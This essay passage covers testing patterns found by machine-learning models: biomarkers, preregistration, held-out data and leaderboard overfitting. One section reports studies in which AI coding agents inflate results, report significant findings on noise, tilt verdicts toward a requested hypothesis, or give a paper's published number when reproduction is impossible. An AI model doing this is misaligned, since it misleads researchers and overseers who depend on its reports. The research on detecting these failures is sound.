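| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
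| All three combined | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The confidence interval is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. For fragment length, it runs from barely better than chance to nearly perfect. The interval for methylation includes 0.78, so methylation might be just as good. Since all the models were tested on the same 25 people, a direct estimate of the difference between two models could be more precise than these intervals suggest, and an overseer should ask for one. The team tried two other combinations, which makes 0.84 the best of six scores, so the winner's curse probably inflates it. By a standard approximation, narrowing the interval around 0.78 to about 0.05 on either side would take roughly 330 people, half of them with Alzheimer's.

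Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may reflect the disease or something about how people collected the data. Sample handling can change fragment length because white blood cells keep dying in the tube after a blood draw, and they release long pieces of DNA into the plasma if a laboratory is slow to separate them from it. If the patients' samples waited longer than the healthy people's, a model could distinguish the patients by the effect of that delay.

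The team tried to reduce such effects by ranking the regions within each person instead of using the raw lengths. Ranking cancels a change that affects all regions equally, but not one that affects some regions more than others. The second cohort helps too, because an accident of the Oxford schedule would have to recur in OPTIMA to produce the same pattern there. But the same practice can occur in two studies, such as drawing patients' blood in a clinic and volunteers' blood next door to the laboratory. A direct check would be to split blood samples from healthy people, process one half of each sample immediately and the other half several hours later, and see whether the score changes.

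Goodfire also applied its final classifier to a Parkinson's disease dataset and got an AUROC of 0.51 (interval 0.41 to 0.62). The company takes this as a sign that the classifier may distinguish Alzheimer's from other brain diseases. That may be right, but a classifier that did not work on that dataset's samples would score about the same. Including some Alzheimer's patients in the same dataset would separate the two explanations.

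Larger tests were already under way when Goodfire published *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection* in January 2026. The study says that the markers are undergoing experimental validation and that a publication will follow. The trade publication GEN reports that Pleiades is in a clinical study at 15 sites in the UK. The clinical study could show whether the large model is useful in practice, but success would not confirm the hypothesis about fragment length, because Pleiades also has access to methylation and the DNA sequence.

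### Keep the explanation separate from the test

Ophthalmologists cannot tell men's eyes from women's in photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. When 26 of them tried to pick the man's eye from pairs of photographs, they were right 51.6 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Neural networks can tell the sexes apart. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) used one to look for the differences.

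They trained and checked a network on 4,746 photographs, then used saliency maps to see which parts of the eye affected its predictions. They also used software to alter photographs so that the network would classify the eye as a man's with more confidence. The altered pictures gained thick tubes that resembled blood vessels and a more prominent optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

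The team had adjusted the software until its pictures were easy to interpret, so they could easily have seen patterns that weren't real. But they used the pictures only to suggest hypotheses. They wrote down 14, for example that the vessels in men's retinas have more branches, and tested them on 100 new photographs without correcting for the number of tests. Nine passed. They retested those nine on another 400 photographs, this time correcting with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, and five passed. In the men's eyes, the vessels had more branches and more junctions, were longer in total, and covered more of one quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker.

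The second test mattered because the first had greatly overestimated the effects. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, the difference in the number of branches was 1.07 standard deviations in the first 100 photographs and only 0.27 in the next 400. If the team had planned the second test around the first estimate, they would have used about 28 photographs, but detecting the smaller effect with a power of 0.8 takes about 420.

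Even the five confirmed differences need another test. The 400 photographs came from 297 people, but the analysis treated every photograph as a separate case. A person's two eyes tend to be alike, so the p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is, and the least certain of the five differences might not remain statistically significant in an analysis that accounts for this. The photographs also came from a hospital that had supplied a third of the images used to develop the network.

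The five differences are not necessarily the ones the network uses, though the earlier version argues that they are because the hypotheses came only from the network. Men's vessels could have more branches while the network relies on something else. Researchers could test this by altering only the vessels in a photograph and checking whether the network's answer changes. An overseer who only wants to know whether the retinas differ can skip this test.

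Delavari and colleagues interpreted the pictures themselves, so another team might have formed different hypotheses. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, compare this problem to an inkblot test, in which people see what they already have in mind. They had outsiders name the pattern.

A neural network predicted from a mug shot alone whether a judge in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, would jail a defendant before trial. Its AUROC was only 0.625, but judges' decisions are hard to predict from any information, and the photograph accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation. Neither the defendants' age, sex, race and skin colour nor the facial traits that psychologists had already studied explained much of the network's success.

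To find out what else was involved, Ludwig and Mullainathan generated pairs of artificial faces that were as similar as possible except in their predicted chance of detention, because pairs of real faces would have differed in too many irrelevant ways. Online participants guessed which face in each pair had the higher predicted chance and learned after each guess whether they were right. Their accuracy rose from slightly above 50 per cent to nearly 70. The participants then described the difference in their own words, and many independently mentioned how well-groomed the person looked.

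To check that the name described something the network had picked up, the researchers had a separate group of participants rate real mug shots for grooming. The ratings were correlated with the network's predictions. The researchers then generated new pairs that did not differ in grooming, and participants named a second feature, how wide or full the face was.

Judges jailed defendants in the least groomed quarter 5.5 percentage points more often than those in the most groomed quarter. The gap between the thinnest and fullest faces was 7 points. Both gaps exceed the 4.8-point gap between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known about either feature.

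These are correlations, and Ludwig and Mullainathan do not claim to have established a cause. They did run an experiment in which volunteers acted as judges and saw faces that software had randomly altered. The volunteers were more likely to jail people with less groomed or thinner faces. Because the alterations were random, nothing else about the defendants can explain the difference. However, volunteers making imaginary decisions may not behave like real judges.

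### Patterns that people can learn but not describe

Some patterns are easier to teach than to put into words. Schut and colleagues studied AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind that learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. They looked for ideas in AlphaZero that were new to human players and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

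They defined a concept as a direction in the network's activations. When AlphaZero considers a move, it explores many possible continuations and chooses the most promising. If a concept explains that choice, the activations should point further in its direction along the chosen line of play than along a rejected one. The method therefore finds the list of numbers v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

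where z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the activations after t moves of the chosen and rejected lines, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the numbers in v. Keeping this sum small makes most of the numbers zero, so the concept involves as little of the network as possible.

The team tested each candidate concept on an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves for it. They kept the concept only if that version could learn from examples to find the right moves in new positions, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the rest because activations from human games could represent those concepts just as well as activations from AlphaZero's games.

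Each grandmaster solved some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn left Black's king exposed enough for White to sacrifice the queen and still come out ahead.

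The improvement is encouraging but uncertain. Of the 13 concepts, the grandmasters did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two. If the lessons had no effect, chance would still produce at least eight improvements in ten changes about 5 per cent of the time. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned only to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would help separate these explanations.

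The study counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure whether people learned the pattern, not whether the pattern is right. This is a minor problem in chess, because AlphaZero's results against strong opponents show that its moves are good. Doctors who learned to recognise the forty-protein pattern from examples could also come to agree with the hospital's system, but they would repeat its mistakes. The overseer would still have to compare their judgements with which patients had the disease.

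Sometimes researchers cannot identify a pattern well enough to restate it. Ludwig and Mullainathan mention a 2021 study by Pierson and colleagues, in which a network predicted patients' knee pain from X-rays better than clinicians could. Something visible in the knee seems to be causing pain that doctors cannot account for, but the researchers could not identify what it was.

### What a simple statement can hide or lose

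An explanation can be accurate about the model and still describe an artifact. An accurate explanation of the pneumonia networks would show that they could recognise the hospital, and anyone would see the problem. But "Patients have shorter DNA fragments" sounds like biology even if the difference comes from delays in the laboratory. The restated pattern therefore needs the same checks for artifacts as the original.

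People may also skip the test because a mechanism sounds convincing. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) gives examples from medicine. Doctors gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to people who had survived a heart attack, expecting to save lives, but the drugs increased deaths from irregular heartbeats. Surgeons treating breast cancer long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible because it seemed obvious that this would prevent the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false.

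Simplifying a pattern can make it much less accurate. If the five retinal differences were independent, the best combination would have an AUROC of about 0.65. Four of the five describe the same blood vessels, so the real figure is probably lower. The network that led to them reached 0.73 on photographs from the same hospital, and *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021) reports 0.93 for a network trained on far more images. The five differences therefore leave out most of what distinguishes male from female eyes.

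An overseer can measure this loss by running the model and its simple version on the same new cases. Comparing people who have the same score on the simple version also helps. If the model's output still separates those with the disease from those without it, the model is using something that the simple version leaves out, which could be more biology or an artifact. A successful test of the simple version does not verify that additional part.

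The tools are still developing. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes early work on a new kind of sparse autoencoder, and asks readers to treat such results like preliminary findings a colleague might share at a lab meeting. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) says that Nanda's team at Google DeepMind no longer aims to understand models completely and prefers work it can test on today's models. It cites research on whether Anthropic's language model Claude recognises that it is being tested, in which a simple adjustment of the activations worked better than more complex methods. Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its internal activations into readable text, and says that plain-language techniques make it easier to detect unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning. A translation can still be wrong, so an overseer should treat it as another source of hypotheses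 to test.

Those translations come from a model that already uses language. Pleiades works with DNA letters and methyl groups and cannot describe anything in words, so people have to supply the concepts. Ludwig and Mullainathan see this as a limit of their own method, which cannot produce a concept people do not yet understand. The probes in the Alzheimer's study had a similar limit, because each tested for a property someone had already thought to measure.

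Other patterns may be impossible to state briefly because they consist of many small effects. A polygenic score, for example, can add up the effects of thousands of genetic variants. Geneticists can still test it by writing down every variant and its weight, calculating the score for new people, and seeing how well it predicts. If the pattern in the forty proteins can't be described more simply, the hospital can likewise write out the complete formula, including how to measure each protein and what score counts as a positive result.

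## Fix the claim and the analysis before the test

Once the formula is written out, the hospital can preregister it along with every other part of the test. This works even for a pattern that nobody understands. If a forecaster seals "rain on Friday" in an envelope on Monday, the forecast will be right or wrong regardless of how it was made. The envelope needs a date and someone to keep it who won't swap it, and "rain" needs a definite meaning.

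### A sample registration

The left column lists what the hospital has to fix, and the right column gives entries it might make for the forty proteins.

| What to fix | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 3.1 of the classifier, with the weights file attached |
| Input processing | The laboratory freezes plasma within two hours of the blood draw, measures the forty listed proteins with the named kit, and runs the attached script on each sample separately |
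| Prediction | The model gives each person a score from 0 to 1, and people with the disease tend to score higher |
| Outcome | Diagnosis under the attached criteria by two specialists who do not know the score |
| Data | The first 200 people with the disease and the first 200 without it who attend two named clinics after the registration date; the clinics draw all blood between 8 and 10 a.m. |
| Pass mark | Pass if the whole 95% confidence interval for the AUROC is above 0.75, fail if it is all below 0.75, otherwise inconclusive |
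| Analysis | The attached code, which leaves out anyone with a missing protein measurement; the test is void if that removes more than 5% of people |
| Attempts | One, with no earlier trial on patients of these clinics; the hospital publishes the result whatever it is |

Together, these entries leave the hospital very little room to make a failed pattern appear to pass, though none of them explains why the proteins are associated with the disease. Without the outcome entry, for example, the hospital could count patients with doubtful diagnoses as sick if their scores were high and healthy if their scores were low. By a standard approximation, a test of this size would need an AUROC of about 0.79 to pass, and would fail at about 0.70 or below.

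A hospital that wants to keep its weights secret can instead publish a hash of the file, a short string of characters that a standard program computes from it. Changing even one weight changes the string, so anyone who later receives the file can confirm it is the one the hospital registered.

### The Duke gene signatures

In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University reported gene signatures for choosing a cancer patient's chemotherapy. They took laboratory-grown cancer cells whose response to each drug was known, and looked for genes whose activity differed between the most sensitive and most resistant cells. They then used those genes to predict how patients' tumours would respond. Duke began three clinical trials that used the signatures to help choose each patient's drug.

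Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, who had also re-analysed the ovarian cancer test, tried to reproduce the signatures. The published methods were incomplete, so they had to work out from the results which steps could have produced them. Their 2009 paper, *Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines*, describes mostly simple errors. Some gene lists were off by one row, so they contained the genes next to the ones the software had picked. For some drugs the labels "sensitive" and "resistant" were swapped, which could have steered patients towards the treatment less likely to help them. Some test samples appeared more than once, with conflicting labels.

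The Duke team corrected some errors, posted new versions of the data, and maintained that the signatures worked. Duke suspended the trials in 2009, restarted them after an outside review, and ended them in 2010. The reviewers had not received the statisticians' latest report. Statisticians at the US National Cancer Institute examined a related lung cancer test from the same group and found that the program could rate the same tumour high risk on one run and low risk on the next. In 2015 a federal investigation concluded that Potti had falsified data, partly by changing patients' recorded responses to make a predictor look more accurate.

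The Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, reviewed the affair in a 2012 report, *Evolution of Translational Omics*. The report recommended that developers lock down the full computational procedure, from raw measurements to prediction, before trying to validate it. It also recommended confirming the procedure on samples that played no part in building it, if possible without knowing the patients' outcomes. A team that later changes the procedure has a new test, which needs its own validation.

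A signature built on swapped labels would probably have failed on new patients, and if the Duke team had locked its signatures, it could not have responded with another version of the same test. Locking would not have corrected the labels, though, and it does not stop anyone from altering the outcomes, so someone other than the test's developers should hold the outcome data.

### When an AI system runs the analysis

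The hospital might also ask an AI agent to analyse the test results. Even without any pressure, the answer can depend on which agent does the analysis. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 copies of Claude Code ten years of trading data for a fund that tracks the US stock market. They asked each copy whether six features of the market had changed. One hundred copies ran on the model Sonnet 4.6 and fifty on Opus 4.6.

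| Feature of the market | Median estimate of change (% a year) | Range of the middle half of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency (how unpredictable prices are) | −0.06 | −0.74 to 1.70 |
| Quoted spread (gap between best buying and selling prices) | −6.21 | −6.63 to −6.21 |
| Realised spread (dealers' profit from that gap) | 4.75 | 2.33 to 7.61 |
| Daily trading volume | 5.84 | −4.60 to 6.09 |
| Volatility within the day | 3.08 | 3.00 to 3.54 |
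| Price impact of trades | −10.31 | −13.23 to −2.89 |

The agents disagreed about whether trading volume rose or fell because 90 of them measured it in dollars and 60 in shares. Both answers can be correct, since share prices also changed. For market efficiency, all the Opus agents used one kind of measure and 87 per cent of the Sonnet agents used another, so the choice of model largely determined the analysis.

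The instructions defined the quoted spread exactly, and the agents nearly agreed on it. Their estimates of the realised spread varied widely, perhaps partly because the instructions compared the trade price with the market price "some time after the trade" without saying how long after. An overseer can find such gaps with little effort by giving several agents a draft registration and made-up data, then checking whether they all compute the same thing.

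Agreement is less informative if the agents have seen each other's work. When Gao and Xiao showed the agents the five highest-rated reports, the spread of estimates shrank by 80 to 99 per cent for some measures, and 62 of 87 agents dropped their original measure of efficiency for the one in those reports. Written criticism from other AI systems had barely reduced the spread.

Agents can also search for a result that someone wants. Asher and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions in which two coding agents re-analysed data from four political science papers that had found little or no effect. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises the results. Under ordinary requests the estimates stayed stable, and the agents identified direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct and refused them. But when the request presented the search as a way to report uncertainty,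 both agents tried many analyses and produced inflated results. The inflation was worst where the original study's design left the most choices open.

The problem persists with newer models. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54 per cent of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88 per cent. An analysis fixed in advance would do so 5 per cent of the time. These agents were free to choose their finding, so the figures do not show that they are worse than the ones Asher and colleagues tested. Some of them corrected their p-values for multiple tests, but the correction was inadequate because they had also used the data to choose which tests to count.

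Gunsilius and colleagues offer a repair that would be impractical with human analysts. They reset the agent and run it again on many random subsets of the data, to see how often it picks the same analysis. They then calculate

λ = Pr(agent picks the analysis, given that its result looks at least as good as the one reported) / Pr(agent picks the analysis)

and multiply the reported p-value by λ. If the agent would have chosen the analysis whatever the result, λ is 1 and nothing changes. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna picked its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant, although it had explicitly tried to restrain its search. With a λ of that size, a p-value of 0.03 becomes about 0.07.

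In simulations, the correction reduced false findings to nearly 5 per cent. It assumes that the person giving the instructions wrote them without looking at the data, so it does not cover someone who keeps rewording the request until the agent finds something. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that specifying the whole analysis in advance would also avoid the problem, but would give up the flexibility that makes agents useful. Losing that flexibility matters during the search for a pattern, but much less during the test, when the hospital has only one question to ask.

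### Who writes the pass mark

An agent can also reach the wrong verdict from sound estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had agents test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 human teams had already analysed. They ran Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (with GPT 5.5) twenty times each. Given a neutral request, Claude Code found support for the hypothesis in 2 of its 20 runs. When told to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, it found support in 18, though its estimates had hardly changed.

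An earlier draft of the study, *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science* by Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, reports that the share of Claude Code's estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 18.7 to 26.0 per cent. Codex was much steadier, with 3 supportive verdicts under the neutral request and 5 under the slanted one.

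The researchers trace Claude Code's change mainly to missing rules. Claude Code wrote a plan in each run before analysing the data, and 11 of the 20 neutral plans contained an explicit rule for the verdict, such as requiring four of six results to be negative and significant. Only 8 of the slanted plans contained one, and 2 of the final conclusions cited a rule from the plan, compared with 10 in the neutral runs. Missing rules cannot explain the whole change, because 18 slanted runs ended in a supportive verdict and only 12 lacked a rule, so at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule also ended in support. A rule offers little protection if the agent writes it after learning which answer someone wants, so the overseer should set it.

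Fixing the quantity to be estimated is not enough either. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents running Sonnet 4.6 a short statement of belief, for or against immigration, and told them to analyse the same kind of data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models and reported one. The two groups' estimates differed in the direction of their assigned beliefs, and the gap was 72 per cent as large as the one between human researchers with opposing views. The gap shrank but did not disappear when the team shuffled the data to remove any real link. A similar gap also remained when every agent had to estimate the same quantity, because the agents could still choose the sample, the adjustments and the type of model.

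Alizadeh and colleagues also tried giving their agents a belief, and saw no clear change in estimates or verdicts. Miao and colleagues used different models and a different task. They made each agent pick one result out of 100, so a preference could influence the outcome more. Agents with opposing beliefs got similar results in the first round of modelling, but their results diverged as they saw more of them, and diverged further when they chose what to report.

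A reader of the final report would probably not notice. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86 per cent of the analyses, and when human experts judged a sample of 40, a majority passed 31. An overseer also cannot rely on picking a more capable model. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) tested fourteen models on simulated data about hospital mergers. The models most likely to reach the right answer under neutral instructions were often the most easily swayed by hints about the desired answer.

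Pressure can also push an analyst towards doubt. Balani and Panda gave a language model summaries of results and varied the instructions. When told to be brutally critical, the model wrongly cast doubt on a real effect in 29 of 30 responses. When told to look hard for significance in a study too small to settle anything, it misjudged the evidence all 30 times, mostly by concluding too confidently that there was no effect. This is a reason for the hospital to define "inconclusive" in advance, along with "pass" and "fail".

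### Registering an experiment on an AI model

An AI system might report a pattern in AI models themselves, for example that a training method makes them more honest. Experiments on AI models offer even more choices than a blood test. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number sway an estimate. The versions differed in the model, the wording and the treatment of extreme answers, among other things. Depending on the version, a researcher could have reported strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

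Vaccaro proposes a registration template for this kind of study. Researchers record:

- the exact model version and settings, and the date of access if they use the model over the internet, since a company can change a model without changing its name;
- the full text of every prompt;
- how they will treat refusals and unreadable answers;
- the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it;
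- the version and instructions of any AI model that scores the answers;
- how many prompts and models they tried while designing the experiment.

If researchers plan to check the result on several models or prompts, they list all of them beforehand and report the results for each. They can adapt the design to early results, but only by rules they have already registered, such as switching to harder questions if accuracy exceeds 90 per cent.

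Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who doubt that registration is worth the trouble when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because a researcher can try hundreds of versions and nobody else will know. That seems right, but it also shows the weakness of her template, which relies on researchers to disclose those trials honestly.

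*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a method that depends less on honesty, for studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument, such as to judge from food diaries whether people ate less. Researchers register the whole procedure, along with rules for which future models qualify, and then run it on the first qualifying model released afterwards. Because that model did not exist when they registered their prompts, they cannot have tuned the prompts to it.

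To test the idea, they took two tasks with no real effect and tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, it failed to do so on the next model 73.9 per cent of the time in one task and 72.7 per cent in the other. About a quarter of the false effects carried over, perhaps because language models share some biases. They also registered a test of their own in March 2026. Of the seven combinations that had produced a false effect on the previous model, six did not produce one on the next model released, Grok 4.20.

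This advice and the rule to lock the model apply to different claims. The hospital wants to know whether version 3.1 of its classifier works, so testing a different version would not answer its question. A researcher who uses a language model to read food diaries is making a claim about what people ate, and that claim should not depend on one version of the model.

### Repairs to a registered test

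The software in a registered test can have faults that need repair. Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had to make repairs in three registered experiments in which a language model proposed rules for tasks such as scheduling production. In *Patching the Protocol*, they classify these repairs by the kind of fault and by whether data collection had begun.

| Kind of fault | What happened | Repair |
|---|---|---|
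| Environmental: the program meets a case it cannot handle | It crashed after producing 37 pairs of test problems | They extended an existing rule for replacing unusable problems, and kept the 37 pairs |
| Feasibility: the registered settings make success impossible | Rules had to pay 20 workers at least 3 units each from a budget of 50 | They raised the budget to 100 before collecting data |
| Correctness: the program runs but measures the wrong thing | Scoring one rule altered the data for the next, so all the rules got the same score | They made the program score each rule on a fresh copy, before collecting data |

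The crash was the least dangerous of these faults because nobody could miss it. The impossible budget might have led the team to conclude that language models cannot design payment rules, and the scoring fault would have produced a complete set of plausible but meaningless numbers. The team caught both in a small trial run and discarded its output.

Chen and colleagues require any repair made after data collection has begun to come with a check that readers can rerun to confirm that the existing data are unaffected. In the first experiment, anyone can verify that the 37 existing pairs were usable under the registered rule. If the hospital's code crashed on the 38th patient, the hospital could publish the old and new code with the first 37 patients' measurements and show that both versions give those patients the same scores. It should record each repair in a dated log in which nobody can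 edit earlier entries.

The evidence for this scheme is three repairs in the team's own work. The scheme also leaves the team some discretion, since a budget of 70 would have removed the impossibility too and might have given different results. The team acknowledges that its checklist does not yet cover how to choose the new value.

### How registration can fail

A dated record controls only what happens after the date. A team could privately try the forty proteins on the test patients, adjust the formula until it worked, and then register it. It could also register twenty useless patterns and report only the one that passed by chance. A public registry run by someone else cannot reveal private trials, but it helps with selective reporting if it shows every entry under the team's name and requires a result for each.

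An outside custodian can stop the hospital from privately trying its program on the test patients by holding their outcomes from the start. The hospital either sends the custodian its locked program or receives the protein measurements without the diagnoses and sends back scores. The custodian then runs the registered analysis and publishes the result and the number of attempts. Under this arrangement, Potti could not have changed the test patients' recorded responses.

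| Problem | Would a public third-party registry fix it? | Would outside custody of the test data fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Many registrations, one reported | Yes, if every entry is public and needs a result | Yes, for tests on those data, if the custodian reports every attempt |
| Registration after a private trial run | No | Yes, if the team never had the outcomes |
| A model that has already read the outcomes | No | Only if the outcomes were never available for training |
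| Loose wording | Only if the registry rejects vague entries | Partly, since the custodian has to be able to run the analysis as written |
| A confounded dataset | No | No |

An AI system may have read the outcomes during training, even if nobody intended it to. Access to the answer changes what agents do. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code were missing. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, recognised this every time when it had only the research files, but only 63.3 per cent of the time when it also had the published paper. With the paper, it tended to give the published number instead of reporting that it could not reproduce the result. For Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, the recognition rate fell from 100 to 90 per cent. Restricting access to a dataset does not help if a paper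 has already reported what is in it, so the sample registration uses people who attend the clinics after the registration date.

Confounding is harder to fix because the hospital can follow a registration and still get the wrong answer. If the sample registration did not set the hours for drawing blood, the forty proteins could pass a locked, public and honestly run test because of when the blood was drawn. But registration lets other people read the plan before the test begins, so a specialist could ask about the schedule while the clinics can still change it.

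## Test the pattern on data kept apart from the search

Once the hospital has locked its formula, it has to choose the data for the test. The easiest choice is a random fifth of the stored blood samples, set aside before the search began. That would expose a chance pattern, but a random split gives both parts samples with the same mix of histories, so any artifact in one part is also in the other. Other kinds of held-out data are harder to obtain but can rule out more.

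| Test data | What a pass helps to rule out | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A random part of the same samples | Luck and overfitting | Anything that affected the whole collection, such as the blood-drawing schedule |
| Later patients at the same hospital | Accidents of one period, such as a faulty batch of chemicals | The hospital's lasting habits |
| Patients at another hospital, with samples sent to the original laboratory | The first hospital's ways of recruiting patients and drawing blood | Faults in the shared laboratory or software |
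| Patients at another hospital, with a different laboratory, instruments and software | Faults in any one laboratory or pipeline | Habits common to all hospitals, and labels that are wrong everywhere |

The order is only approximate. Two hospitals in the same chain may follow the same blood-drawing rules, in which case the second adds little.

A hospital with few samples may use cross-validation, which splits them into, for example, ten parts, trains the model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats until every part has been used for testing. The score will be too high if the hospital also uses this rotation to choose the model's settings. Diaz-Uriarte and colleagues recommend a nested version, with an inner rotation for choosing the settings and an outer one for measuring the result. This is still a series of random splits, so it belongs in the first row of the table. The hospital can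 learn more from the same samples by leaving out a whole processing day or a whole machine each time.

### Artifacts that survive every replication

In the earlier example of a million patterns, 100 were real, and repeated tests on new people removed nearly all the chance findings. Suppose another 100 of the million are artifacts that appear in every cohort, perhaps because every hospital draws patients' blood in the morning, and that they pass every test.

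| Stage | Real patterns left | Chance findings left | Artifacts left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 80 | 50,000 | 100 | 0.16% |
| First replication | 64 | 2,500 | 100 | 2.4% |
| Second replication | 51 | 125 | 100 | 19% |
| Third replication | 41 | 6 | 100 | 28% |
| Fourth replication | 33 | 0.3 | 100 | 25% |

The fourth replication removes more real patterns than false ones, which makes the results worse. If the third replication instead takes place at a hospital that draws everyone's blood at the same hour, there are no differences in timing to produce the artifacts. Only about 5 of them pass by chance, and 79 per cent of the surviving patterns are real. In this example, one test under different conditions separates real patterns from artifacts better than any number of tests under the same conditions.

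### How a test set wears out

Suppose that 1,000 classifiers each decide who is sick by tossing a coin, and the hospital scores them all on the same 100 patients. A typical classifier gets 50 right, give or take 5. The best of the 1,000 will be about 3.2 times that spread above the average, so it will get about 66 right. On the next 100 patients it will go back to about 50. In general, if k classifiers guess at random on n cases, the expected accuracy of the best one is at most

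½ + √( ln k / (2n) )

For 1,000 classifiers and 100 cases, this limit is 69 per cent. Trying a million classifiers would raise it only to 76 per cent, while using 10,000 cases with the original 1,000 classifiers would lower it to 52 per cent. An overseer who knows how many classifiers the hospital tried can allow for this.

The damage is much greater if someone uses the scores to decide what to try next. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe a simple attack on the scoreboards of machine-learning competitions. The attacker submits random guesses, keeps those that scored at least 50 per cent, and combines them by majority vote. The guesses kept are, on average, slightly better than chance on these particular cases, and the vote adds up their advantages. With the same 1,000 coin-tossers and 100 patients, the vote would get about 96 patients right but would still be no better than chance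 on other patients. Even with 4,000 patients, the vote would score about 61 per cent, while the best single coin-tosser would score about 53.

This can happen without anyone cheating. An AI system does much the same thing if it changes its pattern, looks at the test score and keeps whatever helped. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, call this adaptive data analysis, meaning the choice of each analysis depends on the results of earlier ones on the same data.

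One simulation modelled an analyst who makes a mistake that looks like good practice. The data had 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 measurements of pure noise and a randomly assigned label. The analyst kept only measurements that seemed to predict the label in both sets, combined 500 of them into a classifier, and tested it on the same held-out data. It scored over 63 per cent, although no classifier could be expected to score above 50 per cent on new data. The score was inflated because the analyst had already used the held-out cases to choose measurements that happened to fit them.

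### Ways to reuse a test set safely

The usual remedy is to collect new test data after each use. When that costs too much, a custodian can hold the data and limit what the analyst learns from them.

Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, compares a classifier's accuracy on the training data with its accuracy on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training accuracy, which the analyst already knew, so the analyst learns from the held-out data only that the classifier did not overfit. If they differ by more than a set amount, it returns the held-out accuracy with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, it stops answering. In the simulation with pure noise, this prevented the overfitting.

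The method guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is close to the truth until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. But with the constants in the theorem, keeping 1,000 answers within 5 percentage points of the truth at 95 per cent confidence requires a held-out set of about 7 million people, even with a budget of one. If the hospital instead listed its 1,000 classifiers before seeing any score, about 2,100 people would be enough. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their simulation than the proof requires, so the method may work with far less data, but the hospital would then have no guarantee.

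Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, is designed for competitions, where only the best score so far matters. A team that submits a classifier sees a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the team sees the old score again. If the margin is one percentage point, the score can improve at most 100 times, however many classifiers the team submits, so the team learns little about the hidden labels. With a suitable margin, the error in the best score after k submissions on n cases is at most of the order of

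( log(kn) / n )^(1/3)

On an ordinary scoreboard, the attack by majority vote can produce an error of the order of √(k/n), which grows much faster with k.

Reusing a test set does less harm in some real competitions than these attacks suggest. Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a contest to predict the quality of photographs, and the ranking hardly changed because the teams had barely overfitted. Blum and Hardt suggest this is because an analyst who uses the test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old one is in effect already following the Ladder.

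The guarantee covers one participant with one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company that runs 500 copies of an AI agent, each with its own Ladder, effectively has 500 accounts. The custodian should treat all the copies as one participant.

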